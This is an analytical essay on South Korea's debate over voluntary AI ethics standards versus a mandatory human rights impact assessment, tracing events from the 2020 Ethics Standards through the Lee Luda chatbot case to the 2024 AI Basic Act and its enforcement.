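# South Korea's dispute over mandatory AI human rights impact assessment and voluntary AI ethics standards

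## 2020 to 2021: the voluntary ethics standards and the government's case for self-regulation

Since 2020, South Korean officials, civil society groups and the country's human rights body have argued over whether the law should require anyone to check how an AI system may affect people's rights before deploying it. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the ministry) issued voluntary national AI ethics standards in December 2020, while civil society groups wanted binding rules. The National Human Rights Commission of Korea (the Commission) later recommended its own human rights guidelines to the Prime Minister, as Cho reported in *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines... Recommends Government Compliance*. Much of the argument is about the human rights impact assessment, a structured study of how a system may harm people's rights, what its operator will do about that, and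 who checks. The dispute continues, and experts in The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) said that the principles that succeeded the 2020 text also lack binding force.

### The ministry and the Commission

The ministry both promotes the AI industry and leads on the rules for it, so the officials who would have to restrain companies are also responsible for those companies' growth. Under the government's 2019 AI plans, the ministry was to put 488 billion won into a ten-year programme for AI chips. A year later it was writing the country's AI ethics standards.

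The Commission began work in November 2001, according to *National Human Rights Commission of Korea*, a profile by the Asia Pacific Forum, the regional network of human rights commissions. The National Assembly selects four of its eleven commissioners, the President nominates four and the Chief Justice nominates three. The Commission investigates rights violations and discrimination, studies bills and policies, and issues recommendations. It is not responsible for supporting any industry.

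Article 25 of the Commission's founding statute, the *National Human Rights Commission of Korea Act* (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2001), requires the head of an agency to "respect and endeavor to implement" a Commission recommendation and to send the Commission a plan within 90 days. An agency that does not carry out the recommendation must give its reasons, which the Commission may publish. The procedure ends there, so a ministry that disagrees can explain why in a letter and carry on as before, with some embarrassment.

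Article 20 lets the Commission get involved earlier, because agencies must notify it before they make or amend statutes likely to affect human rights. As worded, this duty covers only statutes, so it does not apply to a voluntary ethics text.

### "Approve first, regulate later"

In a speech at a developers' conference on 28 October 2019, President Moon Jae-in promised a regulatory system based on the principle of "approve first, regulate later". This meant moving from a positive list, which allows companies to do only what the law names, to a negative list, which allows anything the law does not prohibit. The speech opens the South Korean government's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which followed in December. The strategy committed the government to produce a negative-list roadmap for AI within a year and to raise the country's regulatory environment from 26th in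 the world to the top five by 2030.

Officials already had a working model in the regulatory sandbox, which lets a company test or sell a new service despite existing law as long as it does not endanger people's lives and safety. By November 2019, they had admitted 40 services to the information technology sandbox. Thirty of these still needed changes to laws or rules before they could operate outside it.

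The last of the strategy's nine headings was "Preventing dysfunction and establishing AI ethics". Under it, the government planned to write ethical standards in 2020, in line with the OECD's May 2019 recommendation on AI. It also outlined a framework law with "minimum protection measures", such as a kill switch. Parliament enacted much of this outline in 2020 as the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, a general law on digital technology that also provides for minimum safety measures. Parliament did not pass a framework law devoted to AI until December 2024.

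### How the ministry wrote the 2020 Ethics Standards

The Ministry of Science and ICT's press release *사람이 중심이 되는 「인공지능(AI) 윤리기준」 마련* (2020) contains the full text of the ethics standards and their drafting history. From April 2020 a research group of AI and ethics specialists compared Korean and foreign principles and wrote a draft. The ministry then spent three months collecting opinions from academics, companies and civic groups. It published the draft on 27 November, held a public hearing on 7 December and presented the final version to a presidential committee on 23 December.

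Civic groups had a hearing, so the process was not closed. The wider public had less time. Jo reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Unveils 'Human-Centered' National AI Ethics Guidelines* that citizens could email comments until 15 December, eight days after the hearing. The three principles and ten requirements that Jo listed from the draft all appear under the same names in the final text.

In September, parliament's research service had asked for comprehensive guidelines and a governing body to assess the potential damage from AI, according to Park's *Bureaucracy weighs in on AI, gives it a to-do list*. The ministry delivered only the guidelines.

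The standards' highest value is "humanity", with three principles under it. Human dignity means that people have a worth no machine can replace, and that AI must not harm their life or their mental and physical health. The public good of society means the well-being of as many people as possible, with access for vulnerable groups. The purposiveness of technology means that AI must remain a tool for human life and that people must develop and use it ethically. This last principle also requires society to encourage and promote AI for human prosperity, which is a goal of industrial policy.

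The ten requirements are more concrete. Each Korean sentence in them ends with either a plain "must" or "must make efforts to", and most requirements contain both.

| Requirement | "Must" | "Must make efforts to" |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Respect equal rights and guarantee those in international human rights law; infringe no one's rights or freedoms | (none) |
| Privacy | Protect privacy at every stage | Minimise misuse of personal information |
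| Diversity | Reflect the diversity of users, minimise bias and apply AI fairly to all | Secure access for vulnerable groups and spread the benefits |
| No harm | Never use AI in order to hurt people | Prepare responses to risks and bad outcomes |
| Public benefit | Use AI for the common interest and positive change; provide education | (none) |
| Solidarity | Consider relations between groups and future generations; give all parties a fair chance to take part | Cooperate internationally |
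| Data management | Use data only for its stated purpose; manage quality so as to limit bias | (none) |
| Accountability | Make clear who answers for what among designers, providers and users | Name a responsible party so as to minimise damage |
| Safety | (none) | Prevent risks; let users control a system that plainly goes wrong |
| Transparency | Tell people beforehand that a product uses AI and what the risks are | Raise transparency and explainability to a suitable level |

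Of the 22 sentences, 14 use the plain "must" and 8 call only for efforts. The softer wording tends to appear where compliance would cost a company money or force a redesign, as with preventing hazards, building in a means of control, or explaining a result. The sentences on safety use only the softer wording. Neither wording was enforceable, but the difference shows where the drafters were already unwilling to ask for a result.

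The human rights requirement comes first and uses a firm verb. It also refers by name to international human rights law, and the Commission's founding act defines human rights by the Constitution, the treaties South Korea has ratified and customary international law. The ministry and the Commission therefore largely agreed from the start on the source of the values. They differed over who has a duty, who checks compliance, and what happens to an organisation that does nothing. The 2020 Ethics Standards name no inspector, no penalty and no office to take complaints from affected people, meaning those whose lives are touched by the output of a system they don't operate.

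The one substantive difference is that the drafters set no fixed order of priority among the principles and requirements, though they acknowledged that these may conflict. They invited the people whom a system affects, directly or indirectly, to seek compromises through continuing discussion. This is a sensible description of ethical reasoning, but a job applicant rejected by a screening program can join that discussion only if someone invites them, and the text requires no one to hold it. Without an order of priority, a company can also weigh an applicant's right to equal treatment against its own convenience and report in good faith that it has followed the standards.

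### The government's reasons, and what they assume about companies

The ministry described the text as "a moral norm and an autonomous norm", in contrast to binding law or guidelines. In the preface, it said the standards were meant to create an environment of self-regulation, in which companies apply norms to themselves without legal duty, outside inspection or penalty. Its stated aim was to avoid holding back research and industrial growth or placing an "undue burden" on companies pursuing legitimate profit. These passages contain four arguments, each of which depends on a belief about how companies behave.

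The case for self-regulation rested partly on flexibility, because AI changes quickly and officials can revise an ethics text without going through parliament. The sandbox figures give this argument some support, since three quarters of the services admitted were waiting for the rules to catch up. But the argument assumes that companies will follow each new version without compulsion and that the ministry will write new versions. Money Today (2026) reports that work on the revision began in December 2025, five years after the ministry had promised a text that would keep developing with technology.

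The argument from industrial growth is that companies will look after safety and fairness because people buy products they trust. Moon said in 2019 that the more people use AI without fear, the more the industry can grow. This argument is plausible for a smart speaker or a translation app, which an unhappy customer can stop using. It is much weaker when the customer is not the person at risk. For example, when an employer buys hiring software, its mistakes harm applicants, who often don't know that a program was involved.

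A 2020 business survey, which the government cited in 2021, also fits poorly with the idea. The Korea Development Institute, a state think tank, asked companies what worried them about AI, and 23.1% named legal liability for AI's decisions, while 12.0% named losing customers' trust through a mistake. The survey measured worries rather than conduct, so it is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to think that reputation disciplines companies better than liability does.

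The ministry wanted to avoid placing an undue burden on companies, but it did not say which burdens would be undue or estimate what any particular duty would cost. A small company may have no lawyer or ethics staff, so a duty to document every system could hurt it more than it would hurt Samsung. But a start-up that cannot afford to examine its product under a legal duty is unlikely to do so voluntarily. The government came close to conceding this in 2021, when it wrote that small companies had limited ability to draw up ethical principles and keep to them.

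The ministry presented the standards as general principles from which each field could develop its own detailed norms. This was a fair answer to the charge of vagueness, provided that the detailed norms arrived and companies behaved well in the meantime. One day after the standards, the South Korean government released its *인공지능 법·제도·규제 정비 로드맵* (2020), a roadmap of 30 legal and regulatory tasks. Eighteen were meant to promote the industry and support the use of AI, and twelve, including the ethics standards themselves, were meant to prevent harm.

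Of the four, I think the weak point in the case is the trust that companies will act for people who are not their customers, rather than flexibility.

No one in government set out to measure the effects of the voluntary standards. The OECD's *Human-Centered National Guidelines for AI Ethics*, a policy-database entry last updated in September 2022, lists the initiative as not evaluated.

### The trustworthy AI strategy of May 2021

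On 13 May 2021, the South Korean government set out its plan for the promised tools in *사람이 중심이 되는 인공지능을 위한 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략(안)* (2021). Four months earlier, a start-up had withdrawn its chatbot Lee Luda after a public scandal, and officials wrote that public confidence was low. In a survey they cited, only 55 of 456 citizens said they would let AI make a decision that mattered to them personally. Respondents also thought regulation was necessary for safe development and did not think it held technology back, contrary to the premise of the 2020 preface.

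Most of the government's plan was voluntary. Developers would get a guidebook that turned principles such as safety and fairness into technical requirements, then a procedure for testing products against it, then a certificate. Industry associations would run the certification, and a council that included manufacturers and service companies would write the detailed criteria. To justify the voluntary approach, the government argued that the market was young, that products varied, and that companies were already making efforts of their own, such as the ethics charters of the internet firms Kakao and Naver. It considered giving certified products priority in public purchasing. It also left open the possibility of studying state certification for fields such as medicine and transport.

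The checklists, too, were for self-inspection. A version for researchers and developers was due in 2021, and versions for providers and users in 2022. One sample question is whether the developer can explain a system's results to the user, who in hiring is the employer.

The government went further for high-risk AI, planning to define the category and require providers to tell people, before a service began, that it used such a system. But it deferred the rights to refuse the system, demand an explanation or contest the result to medium- and long-term review. It also planned technical standards for AI closely related to life and physical safety. The ministry already had the legal power to set these standards but had not used it because the industry was immature. For this and three other legal reforms, the government promised to go only as far as it could without impairing private autonomy.

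The plan also included an impact assessment based on Article 56 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which allows but does not require the government to study how influential AI services affect society, the economy and daily life. Officials intended to test the assessment on public services such as traffic systems and automated administration, later extend it to private services, and recommend improvements. The subjects listed in the article include safety, privacy, employment and users' interests, but not human rights as such. For comparison, the officials described Canada's rule for automated decisions in government, which requires an agency to complete an assessment before it produces the system and to publish the result.

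## 2020 to 2024: the call for a mandatory human rights impact assessment

The Commission took a position on AI law before the ministry had finished its ethics standards. In mid-2020 its standing committee issued an opinion on a bill to promote the AI industry that lawmaker Kim Kyung-jin had introduced in November 2019. Park Cheol-eung reported in *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation* that the Commission wanted such a law to include general provisions on human dignity and on preventing discrimination by AI. Kim's bill had already lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term, so the advice mattered mainly to the drafters of the next bill.

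The Commission worried that programs learn prejudice from their developers and data. It cited an Amazon screening tool that gave women lower scores, and American sentencing software that rated Black defendants up to 77% more likely than others to commit violent crimes. It also cited media reports that 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic and that Korean female celebrities made up a quarter of the victims. The Commission argued that opacity, which matters little in a program that plays Go, is a serious problem in one that makes judgements about people's lives.

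The Commission made a modest request for principles in a statute. In Park's account, it did not yet ask for an impact assessment or an inspector, and its examples of discrimination were American. A Korean example of discrimination followed within months.

### The Lee Luda case

In December 2020 the start-up ScatterLab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. It had about 750,000 users within two weeks, according to *The Rights of the "Affected person"* (Seong-Yi Kim, 2026), an interview with Yeo-Kyoung Chang of the civil society group Institute for Digital Rights. The chatbot made demeaning remarks about gay men and lesbians, disabled people and Black people, and ScatterLab suspended it after about 20 days.

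ScatterLab had built the chatbot from the private KakaoTalk messages of about 600,000 people, which the company had collected through two of its other apps. It trained a language model on such messages and also kept a database of sentences written by women in their twenties, from which the chatbot took its replies word for word. A user could therefore receive a sentence that a real woman had typed to someone else.

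Chang's institute complained to the Commission, which dismissed the complaint because Lee Luda was not human. Chang compares this to a consumer agency refusing a complaint about a faulty care robot because the robot is not a person. The law gave the Commission few grounds to act on an insult to lesbians in general, which has no single victim. *Controversial Cases on AI in Republic of Korea*, a study supported by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), notes that South Korea has no comprehensive anti-discrimination law and no legal means of restricting AI bias against a group rather than a specific individual.

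The privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, had a stronger legal basis for acting. It opened an investigation in January 2021, and in April it fined ScatterLab and ordered corrective measures. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024) sets out the regulator's reasoning. A 2020 amendment allowed companies to process pseudonymised data for scientific research without consent. The regulator found that ScatterLab had not done enough to hide the identities of the people in the messages, and that reusing their sentences in a chatbot's replies was not research. ScatterLab had also collected the data of more than 200,000 children under 14 without a guardian's consent. In August 2025 a court ordered compensation for people whose data the company had misused.

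The case deepened doubts about leaving companies to regulate themselves, as Park and colleagues report, and it encouraged proposals for stricter law. A regulator had used a statute to impose a fine within about four months of the launch, while the 2020 Ethics Standards were unenforceable.

But this contrast is limited evidence. The ministry issued its standards in the month the product launched, too late to influence it. The regulator fined ScatterLab for how it handled data, but privacy law did not cover the remarks that had caused much of the outcry. The regulator also acted after the damage was done, so the fine does not show that an assessment before launch would have prevented the damage. An assessor would probably have asked where the messages came from, but nobody can know whether ScatterLab would have listened.

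Self-regulation had some value. In 2022, after a scandal and a fine, ScatterLab adopted ethics principles and added a system to detect abuse. By the company's own measure, 99.78% of a test version's output was non-toxic. The privacy regulator combined legal requirements with voluntary standards in a self-checklist for AI developers and operators, published on 31 May 2021, which covered both existing legal duties and recommended practice.

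### The declaration of May 2021

On 24 May 2021, eleven days after the government published its trustworthy AI strategy, 120 civil society groups issued a declaration calling for AI policy that ensures human rights, safety and democracy. Six months earlier, the Consumers Union of Korea had published a bill of consumer rights for AI with eight principles, including relief for damage, but the 120 groups wanted a statute.

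Byoung-il Oh, president of the digital rights group Jinbonet, listed the declaration's demands in an article for APC. The groups wanted a national supervision system, transparency and participation, risk assessment and control, and a way for people to get redress. Each demand addressed a gap in the existing rules. Public institutions that built or bought AI systems had no specific duty to ensure accountability. Developers did not have to check their data for bias beforehand or keep records for tracing faults afterwards.

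Oh objects to how the government used ethics codes. Oh writes that officials preferred to "allow first, regulate later", so they built policy mainly on an ethical code as "a guide for self-regulation of companies". This objection would hold even if the code's values were sound.

Two bills from 2021, neither of which Parliament passed, show how widely lawmakers disagreed about regulating AI. The July bill devoted nearly three quarters of its text to developing and using AI. It required developers only to "endeavor" to make their systems trustworthy and had no sanctions for those who did not. The November bill would have imposed specific duties on developers and businesses, set up a deliberative committee for high-risk AI and given users rights. It defined high-risk AI by its effect on life, safety and fundamental rights.

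### The affected person

Rights for "users" can miss the people most at risk. In Chang's example, a global company develops a general AI model, a Korean firm such as KT adapts it for the local market, and a hospital installs it. The industry calls the hospital the user. The patient, whose operation or place in the queue may depend on the output, has no role in that chain. Chang calls the patient the affected person. The *Korea CSO Joint Statement*, a civil society statement on the later AI Basic Act, gives job applicants and loan applicants as further examples of affected people.

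The concept differs from that of a victim, who has already suffered harm and must usually prove what caused it, which is very hard when the program is opaque. Human rights norms for business therefore moved towards prevention, by identifying people who might be harmed and giving them rights in advance. Chang lists these as a right to know that a system applies to them, a right to an explanation and a hearing, and a right to refuse. Chang admits that the right to refuse is unfinished, because it is unclear how one person's refusal should work in a system that operates on a whole population.

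The Commission raised the same concern in its guidelines on AI and human rights, announced in May 2022. It said that people affected by AI had no guaranteed chance to give their views or take part when organisations introduced and ran it. Jinbonet activists had joined the research for the guidelines, but the criticism was the Commission's own and was milder than the groups' attack on self-regulation.

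### The Commission's guidelines of 2022

Cho lists the guidelines' headings as human dignity, autonomy and diversity; transparency and the duty to explain; self-determination; the prohibition of discrimination; human rights impact assessments; and risk grading with the laws to support it. Much of this overlaps with the 2020 Ethics Standards, but the impact assessment and the risk grading are new. Risk grading means sorting systems by the harm they could do, so that stricter duties fall on the more dangerous ones. Impact assessment depends on this grading, because without it a government would have to assess either every system, including spelling checkers, or none.

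The Commission asked the Prime Minister to coordinate the ministries and to have laws enacted or amended. It asked the science minister and the heads of the privacy, communications, fair trade and financial regulators to revise the laws in their fields and to supervise public institutions and private companies.

Some of these regulators already had power over algorithms. The Fair Trade Commission fined the internet company Naver 26.6 billion won in 2020 for favouring its own services in shopping searches, and in 2023 it fined Kakao for steering taxi calls to its own taxis. Both cases concerned unfair competition, so someone whom a hiring program had unfairly rejected could not rely on them. The National Human Rights Commission's request for new law therefore went beyond asking regulators to use their existing powers.

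### What an assessment involves

South Korean public bodies had some experience of human rights impact assessment, though not for AI. Under President Moon, the finance ministry began scoring state institutions on human rights management at the Commission's request, and state companies started carrying out assessments, though no statute required them. Asia Economy reported that the Commission has also urged all public institutions to strengthen the practice. Chang's institute had watched Europeans try such assessments on AI and suggested that the Commission extend its experience to AI too. The Commission planned an AI assessment tool for 2024 that would be voluntary for ministries and companies, and Jinbonet activists helped with the research.

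The National Pension Service (2023) shows how a general human rights impact assessment works. The service approved a plan on 8 August 2023 and trained the staff responsible. In September and October it ranked the issues by importance and went through its checklists, using complaints and public suggestions as evidence. Departments then assessed themselves, and an outside consultancy and a human rights committee checked their answers. By the end of November the service had adopted a list of things to fix.

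Assessing an AI system requires more than this, because someone has to test the system. In a hypothetical case, a public corporation receives 4,000 applications a year for 100 posts and is considering software to score the applications.

The assessors first establish what the software is for and which decision it will influence. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo (2026), in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, distinguishes a program that corrects typing errors in a CV from one that ranks applicants, since the ranking in practice determines who is rejected. Lee adds that a human signature changes little if the official copies the ranking. The corporation therefore records who may overrule a score and on what information.

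The assessors then identify the affected people, who are the applicants, including groups the software might treat worse, such as women, disabled people and graduates of less prestigious universities. APC notes that education and region have long been important grounds of discrimination in South Korea, so the assessors add people from disadvantaged regions. Before the corporation signs a contract, they ask past applicants and disability organisations what could go wrong, so that the answers can still change the decision.

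They judge severity by how seriously a right would be infringed, how many people would be affected and whether the harm could be undone. For example, if they run the software on last year's applications, 2,000 from men and 2,000 from women, it might pass 600 men (30%) and 420 women (21%). At the men's rate, another 180 women would have reached the interview. The gap does not prove discrimination, because the two groups may differ in qualifications that the job really requires, but the corporation now has to find the cause. The harm is also hard to reverse once someone else has the post. No single applicant could have discovered the gap, since each sees only their own rejection.

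Finding the cause requires the seller's documents. According to Chang, public bodies that have to explain a rejection say only that a program supplied by another company gave the applicant a B. Lee advises buyers to secure the right to the developer's documents in the contract. The ministry offers guidance on hiring software in the *2024 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서* (2024), which it produced with the Telecommunications Technology Association. But the guide is reference material, and companies choose which parts to use, so the corporation learns little from a seller's assurance that it used the guide.

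In response to the assessment, the seller might retrain the model, or the corporation might use the software only to check that forms are complete, or decide not to buy it. If nobody in the corporation has the authority to decide against buying, the assessment has little purpose.

The corporation also plans a remedy. It tells applicants in advance that a program will score them, explains results on request, and lets applicants appeal to an official who can change them. If a fault is found later, it reconsiders the applicants it rejected. Finally, it publishes the findings, the objections it received, and its reasons for accepting or refusing each one. It repeats the test after the first round of hiring. Someone outside the personnel department checks the report, because a department that wants the software is poorly placed to judge it.

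### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

An assessment takes money and time. Oh describes opponents of regulation in industry and the conservative press as arguing that the European Union regulates AI because it has fallen behind, and that South Korea should build up its own industry before rushing into rules. The cost argument is weak for a public body. The pension service finished its general assessment in under four months, and public institutions already assess the privacy effects of their systems. MLex's *South Korea adds AI-specific privacy checks to impact assessments for public institutions* (2025) reports that the privacy regulator added criteria for AI in September 2025, so a public body would already be doing part of the work of assessing a hiring system.

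The cost of an assessment is harder for a start-up to bear. Risk grading spares a company that makes a translation app, but it does not help a five-person company that sells hiring software, because a rejected applicant suffers the same harm whatever the seller's size. Public money for testing would help such a company more than an exemption would help the applicants.

Companies also object on the grounds of trade secrets. Chang accepts that publishing source code is a problem and that most people could not understand it, and proposes that an expert third party or a regulator examine the system instead. This answers a good part of the objection, since a rejected applicant needs reasons rather than code. Often the information was never recorded. Chang recalls that during the Lee Luda investigation, the regulator asked ScatterLab how many children under 14 were in its data, and the company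 replied that it did not know because it had kept no record.

Another difficulty is that some models are opaque even to their developers. Chang remembers a Google representative telling a Seoul conference in 2019 that anyone who wanted an accurate cancer-diagnosis tool had to give up transparency. An inspector with full access might still be unable to explain a particular score, but could compare pass rates for men and women, as in the example above, because that requires only the results.

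The risk of box-ticking is the most serious of these problems. There is evidence of it in South Korea, where two institutions could truthfully report that they had carried out a human rights impact assessment. KIHASA, a state research institute for health and social affairs, chose improving its meeting rooms and rest areas as the one main project for its assessment. The pension service ranked issues partly by financial loss and their effect on business results, which are risks to the institution rather than to pensioners.

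Drawing on European research, Chang proposes that affected people take part in the assessment and that the organisation record what it did about their criticisms. This would make an empty assessment easier to expose, though a company can also choose participants who are likely to agree with it. A legal duty to carry out assessments would not solve this, and might produce more empty paperwork, unless someone independent could reject a poor assessment.

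The Commission wanted binding rules, but its own guidelines were not binding, and a company could ignore them as safely as it could ignore the 2020 Ethics Standards. The Commission did at least use its guidelines to ask for legislation, but a rejected job applicant could not demand an assessment under either text.

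## 2023 to January 2026: how the dispute was carried into the AI Basic Act

The ministry began preparing an AI law in 2020, two years before the Commission issued its guidelines. According to Sangchul Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), one of the ministry's agencies wrote the draft, and lawmakers then introduced eleven bills. Korean ministries often legislate through lawmakers because a lawmaker's bill doesn't need the public notice or regulatory impact study required for a government bill. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, advised the ministry in 2021 not to copy the European Union and still prefers separate rules for each field, so he does not side with the civil society groups on regulation.

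### The lapse of the first bill

On 14 February 2023 a subcommittee of parliament's science and ICT committee approved a merged bill that included the principle of "allow first, regulate later". Chang, Lee and colleagues object in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (2025) that the minutes record no substantial debate on the main issues and that the bill gave companies no responsibilities. Civil society groups asked the full committee not to take up the bill. The ministry answered their opinion paper on 26 April, and the groups sent a rebuttal.

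The Commission joined them in August. It recommended that the Speaker remove the principle and add provisions against rights violations and discrimination, including a human rights impact assessment. Chang and colleagues date the recommendation to 21 August 2023, while the Commission's press release is from 24 August.

Park calls the clause declaratory, meaning it stated a policy without creating a specific right or duty. It would have given a hesitant official a statutory reason to wait for harm before acting, though it would not have licensed any product. The ministry eventually dropped the clause. According to Chang and colleagues, the ministry changed nothing else of substance and told companies in closed meetings that it had "minimally incorporated civil society's opposing views". Ministers pressed for a vote before the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary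 term ended that month.

Park places the clause's removal in the next parliament, while Minbyun's digital committee and three other groups (2024) wrote in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* that it had already been dropped in the earlier one. Both can be true because, after the ministry dropped the clause, the lawmakers Kim Sung-won and Kim Woo-young put it into new bills of their own.

### Nineteen bills and one law

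The new parliament opened on 30 May 2024, and its members soon introduced more AI bills. The law firm Shin & Kim counts 19 that went into the final Act: five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both. The whole ruling party signed one of them, Jung Jeom-sik's, which was in effect the government's bill.

Many of the bills differed by only a few clauses. Yeo-Kyoung Chang regards this as a lobbying tactic that gave industry fallback options, and recalls a similar series of insurance bills. The similarity is weak evidence of lobbying, since lawmakers working from the same ministry draft would also have produced similar bills. Park adds that committee members wanted credit for the country's first AI law.

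Minbyun and the other groups compared eleven of the bills in October 2024. Only Kwon Chil-seung's had a clause on prohibited AI, and it left the government to decide what to prohibit. Only Hwang Hee's included rights to an explanation and to object or refuse, but it gave them to "users". Only Lee Hoon-ki's provided for an impact assessment, and it imposed only a duty to make efforts to carry one out. The groups welcomed Lee's clause and asked parliament to make the assessment compulsory at least for businesses that use high-risk AI, but parliament kept the duty to make efforts.

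The committee held one public hearing, on 24 September, and its subcommittee met twice to discuss the bills before the committee merged them on 26 November. The committee also replaced "high-risk AI" with "high-impact AI", a term proposed by the lawmaker Lee Hae-min. In The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI'*, Lee said that the law must protect affected parties as well as users.

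Civil society groups had written a complete bill, but no lawmaker introduced it in time for the merger. They filed it as a petition on 3 December, the day President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law. Parliament impeached Yoon on 14 December. On 17 December the chair of the legislation and judiciary committee argued for passing the AI bill first and fixing it later by amendment, and the full parliament passed it on 26 December. Byoung-il Oh wrote for APC that the parties did not disagree over the Act and that only civil society organisations criticised it.

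### Gains and losses by the groups' own account

In January 2026 Chang named three gains: parliament had left out "allow first, regulate later", included an impact assessment, and added affected persons to the Act's definitions. Chang and colleagues add some smaller gains. The list of high-impact fields now includes the assessment of school pupils. Affected persons can report violations to the ministry, which can investigate and order corrections. Under Article 3, on basic principles, they should be able to receive a meaningful explanation of an AI decision as far as technically and reasonably possible.

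Industry lost little when the clause was dropped, because the Act still leaves most AI systems unregulated and prohibits none. Permission remains the default even without the clause. The groups had wanted a list of banned systems. The government replied that no country outside the European Union had one and that bans could hold back industry. The groups answered that a ban is harder to introduce once companies have built the product, and that developers lose money if they invest in something the state later forbids. This is a good answer to the point about industry, though it assumes that lawmakers can identify unacceptable systems in advance.

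The Act also gave affected persons no remedy. A rejected job applicant can cite the principle in Article 3, but the Act provides no procedure for demanding an explanation or reversing the decision. Parliament exempted AI used solely for defence or national security, which Chang and colleagues say the National Intelligence Service requested.

Park describes the activist groups as highly influential, but Chang concludes that they could not match the power of industry and the ministry. The record partly supports both. The groups helped stop one bill and brought new concepts into the next, but they were much less successful at attaching duties to those concepts.

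### Article 35 and the ethics articles

The impact assessment in Article 35 concerns high-impact AI. CSET's translation of the Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines this as AI that can significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed field. The fields are energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric data in criminal investigations, evaluations such as hiring and lending, transport, public bodies' decisions about citizens, and school assessment. The government can add others by decree.

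Article 35 applies to an "AI business operator" that provides a product or service using such a system. In the official translation, which Park reproduces, the operator "shall endeavor to assess the impact on the fundamental rights of people in advance". Article 34 uses the binding "shall implement" for measures on risk management, explanations, human oversight and records. The drafters chose the weaker wording for the assessment, as the ministry had done for the costlier parts of the 2020 Ethics Standards.

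"Fundamental rights" is also narrower than "human rights", the term the Commission had used. Chang explains that fundamental rights are those in the Constitution, while human rights can include claims that Korean law does not yet recognise, such as the rights of people affected by an algorithm. The assessment must also consider "AI-vulnerable" groups. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) reports that the Act defines these as people who have difficulty using AI products and services. This definition describes poor access to AI, which is a different problem from being affected by its decisions.

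An operator that skips the assessment faces no fine. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for fines of up to 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars): disobeying a ministry order, failing to notify people about high-impact or generative AI, and failing to appoint a required domestic representative. The ministry can investigate labelling, the safety of very large systems and the measures for high-impact AI, but the paper does not list impact assessments among these powers.

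The Act encourages impact assessments by requiring state agencies and other public bodies that intend to use high-impact AI to "give priority consideration to products or services that have undergone an impact assessment". A company that sells hiring software to public corporations therefore has a commercial reason to assess it, but one that sells only to private employers does not. The article does not distinguish thorough assessments from careless ones, and it leaves the content and methods of assessments to the enforcement decree.

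The same Act gave the voluntary approach a legal basis. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's English contents list for the Act (2026), the chapter on trustworthiness opens with Article 27, "AI Ethics Principles", and Article 28, on "private-sector self-regulatory AI ethics committees". Under Article 27, the government may issue principles on safety and reliability, accessibility, and AI's contribution to human life and prosperity. The minister must then publicise and teach the principles and prepare measures to put them into practice, but companies do not have to follow them.

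Article 28 lets organisations set up their own ethics committees. The civil society groups had warned in 2024 that such committees, proposed in several of the bills, could become lobbies for business, and had asked why a statute should support them. Another article allows the ministry to support voluntary testing and certification, the main tool of its 2021 strategy. The Act gave the ministry a standing mandate to promote self-regulation, which had not needed a statute before.

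### The campaign for delay

The Act was due to take effect on 22 January 2026. On 17 April 2025 the lawmaker Hwang Jeong-a introduced a bill to postpone its regulatory provisions for three years. Supporters of delay had a reasonable case. Canada's AI bill, from which Korean drafters had taken the term "high-impact", had died in January 2025, and the United States was moving against regulation. In November the European Commission proposed delaying its own high-risk rules by up to 16 months. Korean start-ups complained of undue burdens and admitted they were not ready. The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents global software companies, reported fears that the duties would hinder innovation and reduce investment.

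*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, approved of the Act's strategy and its support for industry but called its regulatory requirements blunt. It argued that putting all three into one law made any mistake more damaging. Park describes the combination as a deliberate trade, because officials hinted to him that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting AI and had accepted regulation to win over activists and progressive lawmakers. If so, delaying only the regulatory requirements would have given industry its part of the trade three years before the activists and lawmakers got theirs.

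The Commission took up the matter on 1 September 2025. MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025) reports that the Commission asked the Speaker for "careful consideration" of the bill and defended the provisions as necessary. This was milder than its 2023 demand to delete a clause, and the Commission was now defending an Act that had left out much of what it wanted. On 2 July, the ministry had denied that it had decided on a three-year delay. Hwang's bill failed to win support in committee.

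The case for delay was weakest for the optional impact assessment, because postponing it would have saved little money and would have removed the incentive that public purchasing gave to carry one out.

### Employers and hospitals as "users"

The ministry instead reduced the Act's reach through the enforcement decree and guidelines, a first draft of which it published on 17 September 2025. The Act divides AI business operators into those that develop AI and those that use a developer's AI to provide products or services. The Future of Privacy Forum had read this as roughly the distinction between a developer and a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. On that reading, a hospital using a diagnostic program would have duties.

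The ministry read the second category as companies that pass AI on to customers. In Park's example, company A develops hiring software, company B resells it, and company C uses it to judge an applicant, D. European law places duties on A and C for D's benefit. Under the ministry's guidelines, A and B are the business operators and C is a "user", whom A and B must protect. D is an affected person, and only the impact assessment is for D's benefit.

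Minbyun and the other groups had pointed out this ambiguity before the Act passed, asking whether a hospital would count as an operator or a user. Chang calls the ministry's answer the biggest problem with the Act, because a misdiagnosed patient cannot use the law to demand an explanation from the hospital. According to Park, the ministry wanted to avoid burdening every industry that uses AI. That is a serious concern, since a small firm that buys a hiring program could otherwise face duties written for AI companies. But the employer decides how much weight to give the program's scores and who may overrule them. The software company may not know either of these things, so an assessment by that company alone would miss them.

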